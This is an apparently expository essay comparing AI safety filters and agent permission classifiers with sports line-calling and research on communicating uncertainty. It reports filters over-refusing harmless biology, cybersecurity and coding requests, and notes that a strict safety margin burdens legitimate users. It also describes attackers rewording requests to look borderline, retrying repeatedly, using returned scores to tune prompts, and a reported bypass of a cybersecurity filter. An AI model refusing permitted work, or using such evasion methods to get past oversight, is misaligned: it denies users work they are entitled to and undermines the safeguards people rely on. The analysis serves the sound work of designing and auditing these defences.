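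The same filter does better where harm is more common. If 1 request in 100 from a group of suspicious accounts is harmful, two-thirds of the requests it blocks there are harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter boundary for accounts the company considers higher risk. But an account may be under suspicion because of earlier false positives. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) reports that repeated flags in OpenAI's coding tool could send all of a user's requests to a weaker model. A security engineer whose normal work triggers the filter 5% of the time would average five false flags in 100 requests, as many as other users, at a rate of 0.5%, would get in 1,000.

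### A cheap classifier, then a stronger one

Anthropic's first published system of this kind, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for requests and another for replies. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In the 2026 successor, a linear probe checks every exchange first. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. During a month of real traffic, in which the filter scored exchanges without blocking them, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of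 the escalated exchanges. If people had done the second stage's job at a service with 10 million decisions a day, they would have had to review 550,000 exchanges daily.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, and hired people to attack them:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attacks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
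| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear. The security improvement is less certain because attackers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found about four on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The two-stage design doesn't explain most of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, since the researchers' own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

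Some refusals are correct, so a refusal rate isn't an error rate. But if 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the system refuses 0.05% of exchanges, at most a fifth of its refusals can be correct.

The second stage works partly because its mistakes differ from the first stage's, as with a useful repeat of a medical test. The probe and the separate classifier agreed less about which attacks were dangerous than two separate classifiers did, and combining them blocked more attacks.

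OpenAI's filter for GPT-6 Astra has a similar structure. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the reply is too dangerous. For some higher-risk uses, a monitor of the model's internal activity can pause a reply while a second check runs. If the second check finds no harm, the reply continues, so a false alarm only delays it.

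SecureBio, an outside group, tested Astra's biology safeguards. They refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's previous model. They also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio's prompts aren't a sample of real traffic, but if harmful requests are as rare as in the example above, nearly all the extra refusals in everyday use would be of harmless requests.

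### A middle label, and disputes about the right one

Some filters have a third output for doubtful texts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen Team, describes a filter that labels texts "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The "controversial" label covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on which policy applies.

The team couldn't find many examples of such content, so it used disagreement between models to identify them. It split its training data in half and trained two models on one half, using different mixes of safe and unsafe examples to make one model strict and the other lenient. Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked text as "controversial" where they disagreed. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

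The middle label doesn't settle what happens to the text. An operator can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe. The better choice depends on who labelled the test. These are F1 scores for the largest version, on a scale from 0 to 100 where a high score requires both catching most harmful texts and raising few false alarms:

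| Test | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis (English prompts) | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation (English prompts) | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| RTP-LX (Arabic prompts) | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| Arabic results in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) | 80.8 | 91.1 |

The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 over seven English prompt tests, but it used the better mode for each test. An operator who had to pick one mode for all seven would average about 86 with either, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older filter. Operators can realistically expect the higher figure only if they know which policy they want and have checked which mode matches it.

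The test labels above reflect policies, whereas a line call in tennis has one right answer, even if nobody can measure it exactly. The people who wrote those policies disagreed, more about requests than about replies. The Qwen Team suggests that some labellers allow a borderline request because the model may still answer it safely, while others want to stop it before it reaches the model.

Repeated runs can also reveal unclear cases. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, ran its action filter several times on the same cases. When the filter allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the usual cause was an unclear policy or prompt, which the company then tightened. This test misses cases in which the filter is consistently wrong.

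### Answering in part

A developer can also train the model to give a borderline request a limited answer. OpenAI introduced this approach, called safe-completions, with GPT-5 in 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes why the older approach of training models to either comply or refuse was brittle. For example, the older o3 model fully answered a question about pyrotechnics but refused the same question in another wording because it sounded more malicious.

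The new training judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

Suppose a full answer to a borderline question has helpfulness h = 1 but safety s = 0.3, for a reward of 0.3. A bare refusal has s = 1 but h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview without operational detail might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours the overview. For example, the policy allows a broad description of how car thieves work, but not instructions.

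A model trained to satisfy a safety filter also has to be rewarded for helpfulness. When the Qwen Team trained a small model only to satisfy its filter, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if the 96.6% covers all of them, the model refused at least 135 of the harmless ones. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%.

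OpenAI's best-controlled comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of answers safe for the model trained with the new method, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. The new method's unsafe answers also seem to be less harmful. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, and an OpenAI model graded these answers.

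A partial answer can also have a lower expected loss than passing or blocking the request. The earlier comparison assigned a loss of 100 to a missed harm and 5 to a wrongful block. If a partial answer has a loss of 10 when the request is harmful and 2 when it is harmless, its expected loss is 2 + 8p. This is lower than the expected loss from passing when p is above 0.022, and from blocking when p is below 0.23. A partial answer doesn't require a reviewer, but these values are reasonable only if the omitted details are hard to get elsewhere. OpenAI warns in its system card that users can also combine individually acceptable steps from several sessions into something harmful.

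### Switching to a less capable model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that send doubtful requests about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker Claude model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity filter to block many requests that were probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". Metrologists would call it a guard band. Anthropic made the margin much wider than for any earlier model.

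Switching flagged requests to a weaker model makes a wide margin more tolerable, because a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer. Suppose this reduces the loss from a false positive from 5 to 1, and the weaker model prevents the harm as well as a block would. The best threshold then falls from a 4.8% chance of harm to about 1%. Developers need to check that the weaker model prevents the harm this well each time they change it. According to Anthropic, biology requests to Fable 5 and 5.1 now go to Opus 5, while requests about offensive cybersecurity techniques go to the older Opus 4.8.

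At launch, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5's safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal". Even basic questions about cancer triggered a fallback to a weaker model, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on one programming benchmark, so outside testers were measuring the weaker model.

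In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology filter should catch and retrained the filter. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. If the mix of requests was similar, about six in seven of the earlier fallbacks were triggered by requests the company now considers safe enough to answer.

OpenAI warns some users that additional safety checks may take time, and lets them wait or retry with a faster but less capable model. Users who need a quick, simple answer can switch to the weaker model, and those with a difficult task can wait.

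### Treating uncertain users as minors

ChatGPT has different rules for users under 18, including a block on graphic sexual content. OpenAI estimates a user's age from signals such as their stated age, how long the account has existed and when it is active. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the under-18 rules and lets adults prove their age. This is guarded acceptance, since a user gets the adult version only if the evidence is clear.

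An adult can appeal with new evidence by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Adults can also verify their age in advance to avoid the prediction. This appeal is much easier to settle than one about whether a text is harmful, because age is a fact that a document can establish.

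Adults bear the burden when an age-detection system mistakes them for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who resented having to provide more personal data to correct OpenAI's mistake. Some adults will presumably put up with the restrictions instead, so they won't appear in the appeal figures. Teenagers whom the system takes for adults won't appear there either, because they have no reason to complain.

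### Coding agents that hand back control

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a user's computer. It used to ask for permission before running many of them, but in "auto mode" a classifier decides whether to allow them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at greater length about any action the first has flagged.

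| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Here the second stage lets more dangerous actions through. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms but misses one more dangerous action. That is a good trade unless missing a dangerous action is nearly 800 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

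The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code may or may not want it to overwrite the shared history, and more computing power won't resolve that ambiguity.

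When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands control back to the user. If false positives were independent, a harmless agent would get three in a row about once in 16 million tries. Three consecutive blocks therefore usually mean that the agent keeps attempting something risky or that the classifier keeps misclassifying the same task, either of which a person should review.

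A human reviewer may not be very attentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

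The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users do. Real sessions show a similar pattern, but the evidence is less conclusive. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. People also pay more attention to decisions that seem important. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may therefore pay more attention when a system rarely asks them to decide and clearly explains why than when they see their fiftieth routine prompt.

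### When people aim for the grey zone

People who want something forbidden from an AI model can change how they ask, whereas a footballer can't choose to be exactly 4 cm offside and a patient can't choose a troponin level. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers present dangerous tasks as ordinary research. If a filter reliably allows borderline requests, attackers have a reason to make forbidden requests look borderline.

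Attackers can change the odds that the designers measured. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 grey-zone requests are harmful, so the designers decide to allow them all. Attackers learn this and send 40 more harmful requests. The harmful share rises from 1% to 4.8%, just above the point where blocking becomes the better choice in the earlier example. Designers who copy the leniency of football's offside rule therefore have to keep measuring the harmful share after launch.

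Attackers can also try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, a filter that stops 99% of them has only a 37% chance of stopping 100 in a row. OpenAI therefore tests whether its models withstand a series of attacks, and it monitors accounts as well as single messages.

A safety margin helps because an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only content that is probably harmless. However, outsiders may still consider the bypass dangerous. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity filter and got the model to identify several software flaws. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more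 than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

Leniency is safer when it depends on something harder to fake than wording. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer more permissive access to users whose identity or organization they have checked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for instance, reports that the Claude model with the strictest filters is also available to selected users with fewer filters, under the name Mythos. Identity checks can also fail, because someone can steal a trusted account or misuse their own.

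### Errors that leave no trace

When a retinal scanner misses disease in a patient, a later examination may reveal the mistake. A blocked request usually has no such follow-up, because the person doesn't get the answer and nobody learns what they would have done with it. Someone who did get a harmful answer is unlikely to report it. Anthropic's set of real dangerous actions has just 52 cases, compared with 10,000 ordinary ones, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice and label it.

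Random audits of blocked requests can measure how often a filter blocks wrongly, but not how many harmful requests it misses. If reviewers check 400 randomly chosen blocked requests and judge 8 of them harmful, then about 2% of all blocks are correct, with a plausible range of 1% to 4%. Developers can also audit a new filter before it affects anyone by running it on real traffic without letting it block anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did.

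Finding missed harms this way is much harder. In the example at the start of this section, the filter wrongly allowed 1 harmful request in a million. A random sample of 10,000 allowed requests would have only a 1% chance of including one. Auditors can instead sample heavily just below the threshold and lightly elsewhere, then weight the results to compensate. If they check 1 in 100 requests near the threshold, each harmful request they find represents about 100. This won't reveal harmful requests that score very low, so developers also need to test the filter with harmful examples of their own.

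Privacy rules limit all these audits. OpenAI has agreed not to store any data from some customers, and it warns that it can't always explain afterwards why it stopped their conversations.

Appeals help identify the types of mistakes a filter makes, but they are a poor way to count them. If 1% of the 5,000 wrongly blocked users in the example complained, the developer would get 50 reports. From those reports, the developer couldn't tell whether the filter had wrongly blocked 50 users or 50,000. Anthropic (2026) lets users report mistaken flags through its apps or an appeal form, and uses the reports to adjust its filters.

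Users can report a block only if they notice it. Fortune (2026) describes an early safeguard in Fable 5 that quietly weakened its answers about advanced AI development. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't have known whether the filter or the model was responsible. After a backlash, Anthropic replaced this safeguard with a visible switch to another model.

### Who pays for strict and lenient defaults

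If a filter allows borderline requests by default, the risk falls mostly on people who don't use the model and can't appeal, such as the owners of a hacked network. Blocking those requests instead burdens harmless users, especially those whose work resembles the forbidden kind. This burden can be hard to see in an average refusal rate. If virology makes up 0.1% of requests and all the wrongful blocks fall on it, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% of all requests blocks half of the virology requests.

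A strict default can exclude a lot of legitimate security work. OpenAI tested Astra on defensive tasks, including building working demonstrations that a software flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of those demonstrations under the standard safeguards and 92% under the safeguards for verified defenders. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists less specialized, routine jobs that had also triggered OpenAI's filter, such as reviewing how a program stores its passwords and assessing a known flaw in a software component. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, repeated signals in its programming interface can lead the company to limit access temporarily while it reviews the activity.

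In biology, the August update mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that professional researchers can't yet use it for drug development. Legitimate research does overlap with dangerous work. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it.

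A filter's errors can also affect speakers of some languages more than others. On the RTP-LX test, an older filter called WildGuard scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. The Arabic score doesn't show whether the filter missed harmful texts or blocked harmless ones, and the two failures hurt different people. To find out whether speakers of a minority language or dialect face more wrongful blocks, a developer has to test the filter on harmless texts that those speakers wrote.

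Verification programs help only some of the people burdened by strict defaults. Individuals can apply for OpenAI's cybersecurity program, but its biology program accepts only organizations. A student whose university hasn't joined the biology program gets the strict default even for a harmless project.

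## Telling people how uncertain a decision was

When a filter blocks a harmless request, the user rarely learns how close the decision was. A tennis player who sees on the screen that a ball was in by 1 mm doesn't learn how large the measurement error might be. Designers could disclose this uncertainty for two different reasons.

An automated system can report its uncertainty to help someone else decide. For example, a filter can pass its estimate to a reviewer, and Collins and Evans suggested that a tennis umpire might keep the final say on close calls and use the system's stated confidence as an aid. A system can also report its uncertainty to explain a decision it has already made, in which case nobody acts on the figure, except perhaps to appeal.

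If a system has the final say, stating its uncertainty can only explain its decision. The designer still needs a rule for close cases, because a 59% chance that the ball was in doesn't determine who gets the point.

### Error circles and health warnings

Collins and Evans wanted broadcasters to draw an error bar or a dotted circle around the ball to show where it might really have been. The circle would become an oval if the errors were larger in the direction of travel. A 9 mm margin around Nadal's ball in 2007 would have been about an eighth of the ball's width, which viewers could easily see in a close-up.

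Collins and Evans also wanted a confidence figure for each call. A cricket commentator could then say that Hawk-Eye was "99.9% sure" the ball would have hit the wicket, so the umpire was right to give the batter out, or that it was only 90% sure, so the umpire was wrong. The second remark makes sense only if the cut-off for giving a batter out is above 90%, and that cut-off can't be derived from the confidence figure. Hawk-Eye's patent application mentioned such a probability threshold, and they asked for a fuller explanation of it.

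Their third proposal was a "health warning" on every reconstruction, to remind viewers that they are looking at a calculation from imperfect data. They thought it might even be worth requiring by law. They had met university professors with strong technical backgrounds who hadn't realized that Hawk-Eye's replays were reconstructions. Collins later criticized the goal-line graphic from the 2019 Manchester City match for its realistic grass and for giving the distance to a tenth of a millimetre. He would draw the ball as a plain disc with a fuzzy edge.

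Roger Pielke, who studies science policy, disagreed that viewers need to be told how uncertain a call is. His blog post *Technology Aids in Referee Decision Making* (2013) points out that human line calls never came with error statistics either. Research on weather forecasts suggests that the public understands uncertainty even when forecasts don't include it, and Pielke expected the same of sports fans, who see many expert judgments and their outcomes. He asked the critics for evidence of harm.

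The comparison with weather is weaker than it looks, because people find out whether it rained but seldom find out where a ball really landed, so they can't learn from experience how often the system is wrong. Still, Pielke was right to ask for evidence. Collins and Evans offered only anecdotes, and they had found newspaper readers who questioned Hawk-Eye's precision unprompted. Researchers could help settle the matter by showing viewers the same close call with and without an error circle, and asking how likely it is that the ball was in.

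### Hidden and visible rules

When viewers don't know the rule for close cases, a correct decision can look like a mistake. The Premier League has had an offside tolerance since 2020–21, but the BBC calls it "little known". The tolerance is 5 cm, roughly the width of the green line on the league's offside graphic. In November 2025, Gudmundsson's toe appeared inside that line and the goal stood, which was correct under the league's rule but looked wrong. Viewers also often can't tell which part of the body counted, because the graphic's vertical line stops at the defender's arm, although the software continues it to the correct point on the upper arm.

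The BBC asks whether the images should show the tolerance. They probably should, since a labelled 5 cm band would be very easy to add and players couldn't exploit it.

Cricket displays its rule on the screen with the words "umpire's call". In a 2012 paper listed on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* page, Collins and Evans argue that cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and tennis uses it badly, with particular attention to how each sport conveys uncertainty. But Kohli and Stokes objected to cricket's display because it shows a ball hitting the stumps next to a verdict of "not out".

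An error circle would help with only a minority of these balls, because the umpire's call zone is probably much wider than the tracking error. An accurate graphic would make this obvious, and the rule would look even less fair to people who think it exists to cover tracking error. Cricket's administrators would have to defend the rule on its other grounds, such as respect for the umpire's judgment.

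### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Organizations often worry that it does. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text with a statistic in it, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain (1,484,000). One group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Another read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

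| | No uncertainty stated | Range | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The small drop for the range could be due to chance, but when the researchers pooled their four online experiments, the range did lower trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal statement. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. The fifth experiment used a live BBC News article with 1,531 readers, some of whom saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

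Later studies mostly agree. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 10,519 people in 12 countries saw a COVID-19 hospitalization rate. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on the same 7-point scale, and a vague verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. The effect was indistinguishable from zero in 23 of them.

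The kind of uncertainty may matter. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, while reporting disagreement among experts slightly lowered it. The country may matter too. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary of a health trial made it seem less trustworthy to Norwegian participants, but the effect was much smaller in the United States and could have been due to chance.

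Admitting uncertainty may also limit the loss of trust when a decision turns out to be wrong. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictitious health authority's statement that a vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation, then told them that new data showed a link. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start.

These results are reassuring for statisticians, but they apply less well to line calls and filters. The participants were reading about statistics and had nothing at stake, whereas a player who has just lost a break point has reason to be angry. Partisanship could also matter. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration didn't change how they reacted to uncertainty in migration figures. But Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public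 trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, predicted that admitting uncertainty would reduce trust more among people who already agreed with the evidence. If that holds in sport, an error circle might annoy the fans who benefited from a call more than those who lost by it.

People who report a system's error may also be tempted to understate it. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones.

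### How people read an AI system's confidence

When a person still has to decide, a machine's stated confidence should help them judge when to follow it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge whether a language model's answer is correct from its wording alone in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct.

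With the models' usual explanations, participants were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the correct answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

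Participants did respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". The researchers simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. With these responses, participants' estimates were more accurate, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better. When they disagreed with the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

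Those models are old, but *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment with the same problem. Confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-scoring recommendations but did not improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. As with escalation, a warning about uncertainty helps only if the person can resolve it.

The form of the warning also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them find its errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations in the answer led them to check outside sources less. Describing confidence in words is imprecise too. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean. The effect of the AI's certainty on a person's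 own confidence can also be slight. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a 7-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high.

A track record may work better than a confidence figure for each case. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that people's acceptance of AI answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. A tournament could publish how often its system was wrong in tests on balls within 5 mm of the line. Players would learn more from that than from a certificate.

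### What disclosure costs

Telling people that a decision was close encourages them to appeal. Suppose an operator sends such a notice in 20,000 cases a day, and the share of people who appeal rises from 1% to 10%. Reviewers then get 2,000 appeals instead of 200. At three minutes each, that is 100 hours a day instead of 10, or about 17 reviewers instead of two. The extra reviewers may be worth paying for, because most mistakes should be in close decisions, but an operator who can't pay for the reviews shouldn't offer them.

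A precise figure can also mislead. The 59% for Nadal's ball depends on an assumed distribution of errors, so nobody should claim more precision than "about 6 in 10". Scores from uncalibrated filters are more misleading. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to an 8% chance of harm, telling a user that their harmless request was "90% likely to be harmful" would be false and insulting.

Telling users how uncertain a filter's decision was can also help attackers get past it. Suppose a forbidden request scores 0.90, the filter blocks anything above 0.50, and an attacker can lower the score by 0.02 with each successful change of wording. If the filter returns only "blocked", the attacker gets the same response after each of the first 19 successful changes and can't tell which ones helped. If it also returns the score, the attacker can keep every change that lowers it and discard the rest. Operators should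 therefore give exact scores and thresholds to reviewers and outside auditors, but not to users.

### A notice for one close call

A tennis tournament has less to hide, because a player can't use the margin to aim a ball. If Nadal's shot landed today, the notice could read:

> The system called the ball in, measuring it as 1 mm inside the outer edge of the baseline. Its error is less than 9 mm on about 19 shots out of 20, so the ball probably landed between 8 mm out and 10 mm in. The chance that it was in is about 6 in 10. When a call is this close, the tournament follows the reading, whichever player it helps. This call is final. If you think the system has a fault, you can ask the chair umpire to have it checked before the next point. After the match, you can ask the referee for the tracking data.

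The 9 mm comes from Collins and Evans's "as if" calculation, and a real tournament would need a tested figure for its own courts. The notice gives a reading with a range because, in the experiments, that format reduced trust only slightly. It also states the odds, because van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling a range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was, so a player may not realize that 9 mm is a lot when the ball was 1 mm in.

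The tournament would have to create both routes at the end, since players currently can't appeal against a live call. Neither reopens the close call, because nobody on the court has better evidence than the cameras. But checking for a fault in the system could prevent another mistake. A shorter version would be enough for the stadium screen: "In by 1 mm. Too close to be certain. The reading stands."

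A filter's notice needs the same parts with less detail. It could name the policy the request seemed to break, state that the decision was close and that no person had reviewed it, explain that the operator blocks doubtful requests of this kind, and link to an appeal form. The operator would store the score and the threshold with the case, so whoever handles the appeal can see how close the decision was.
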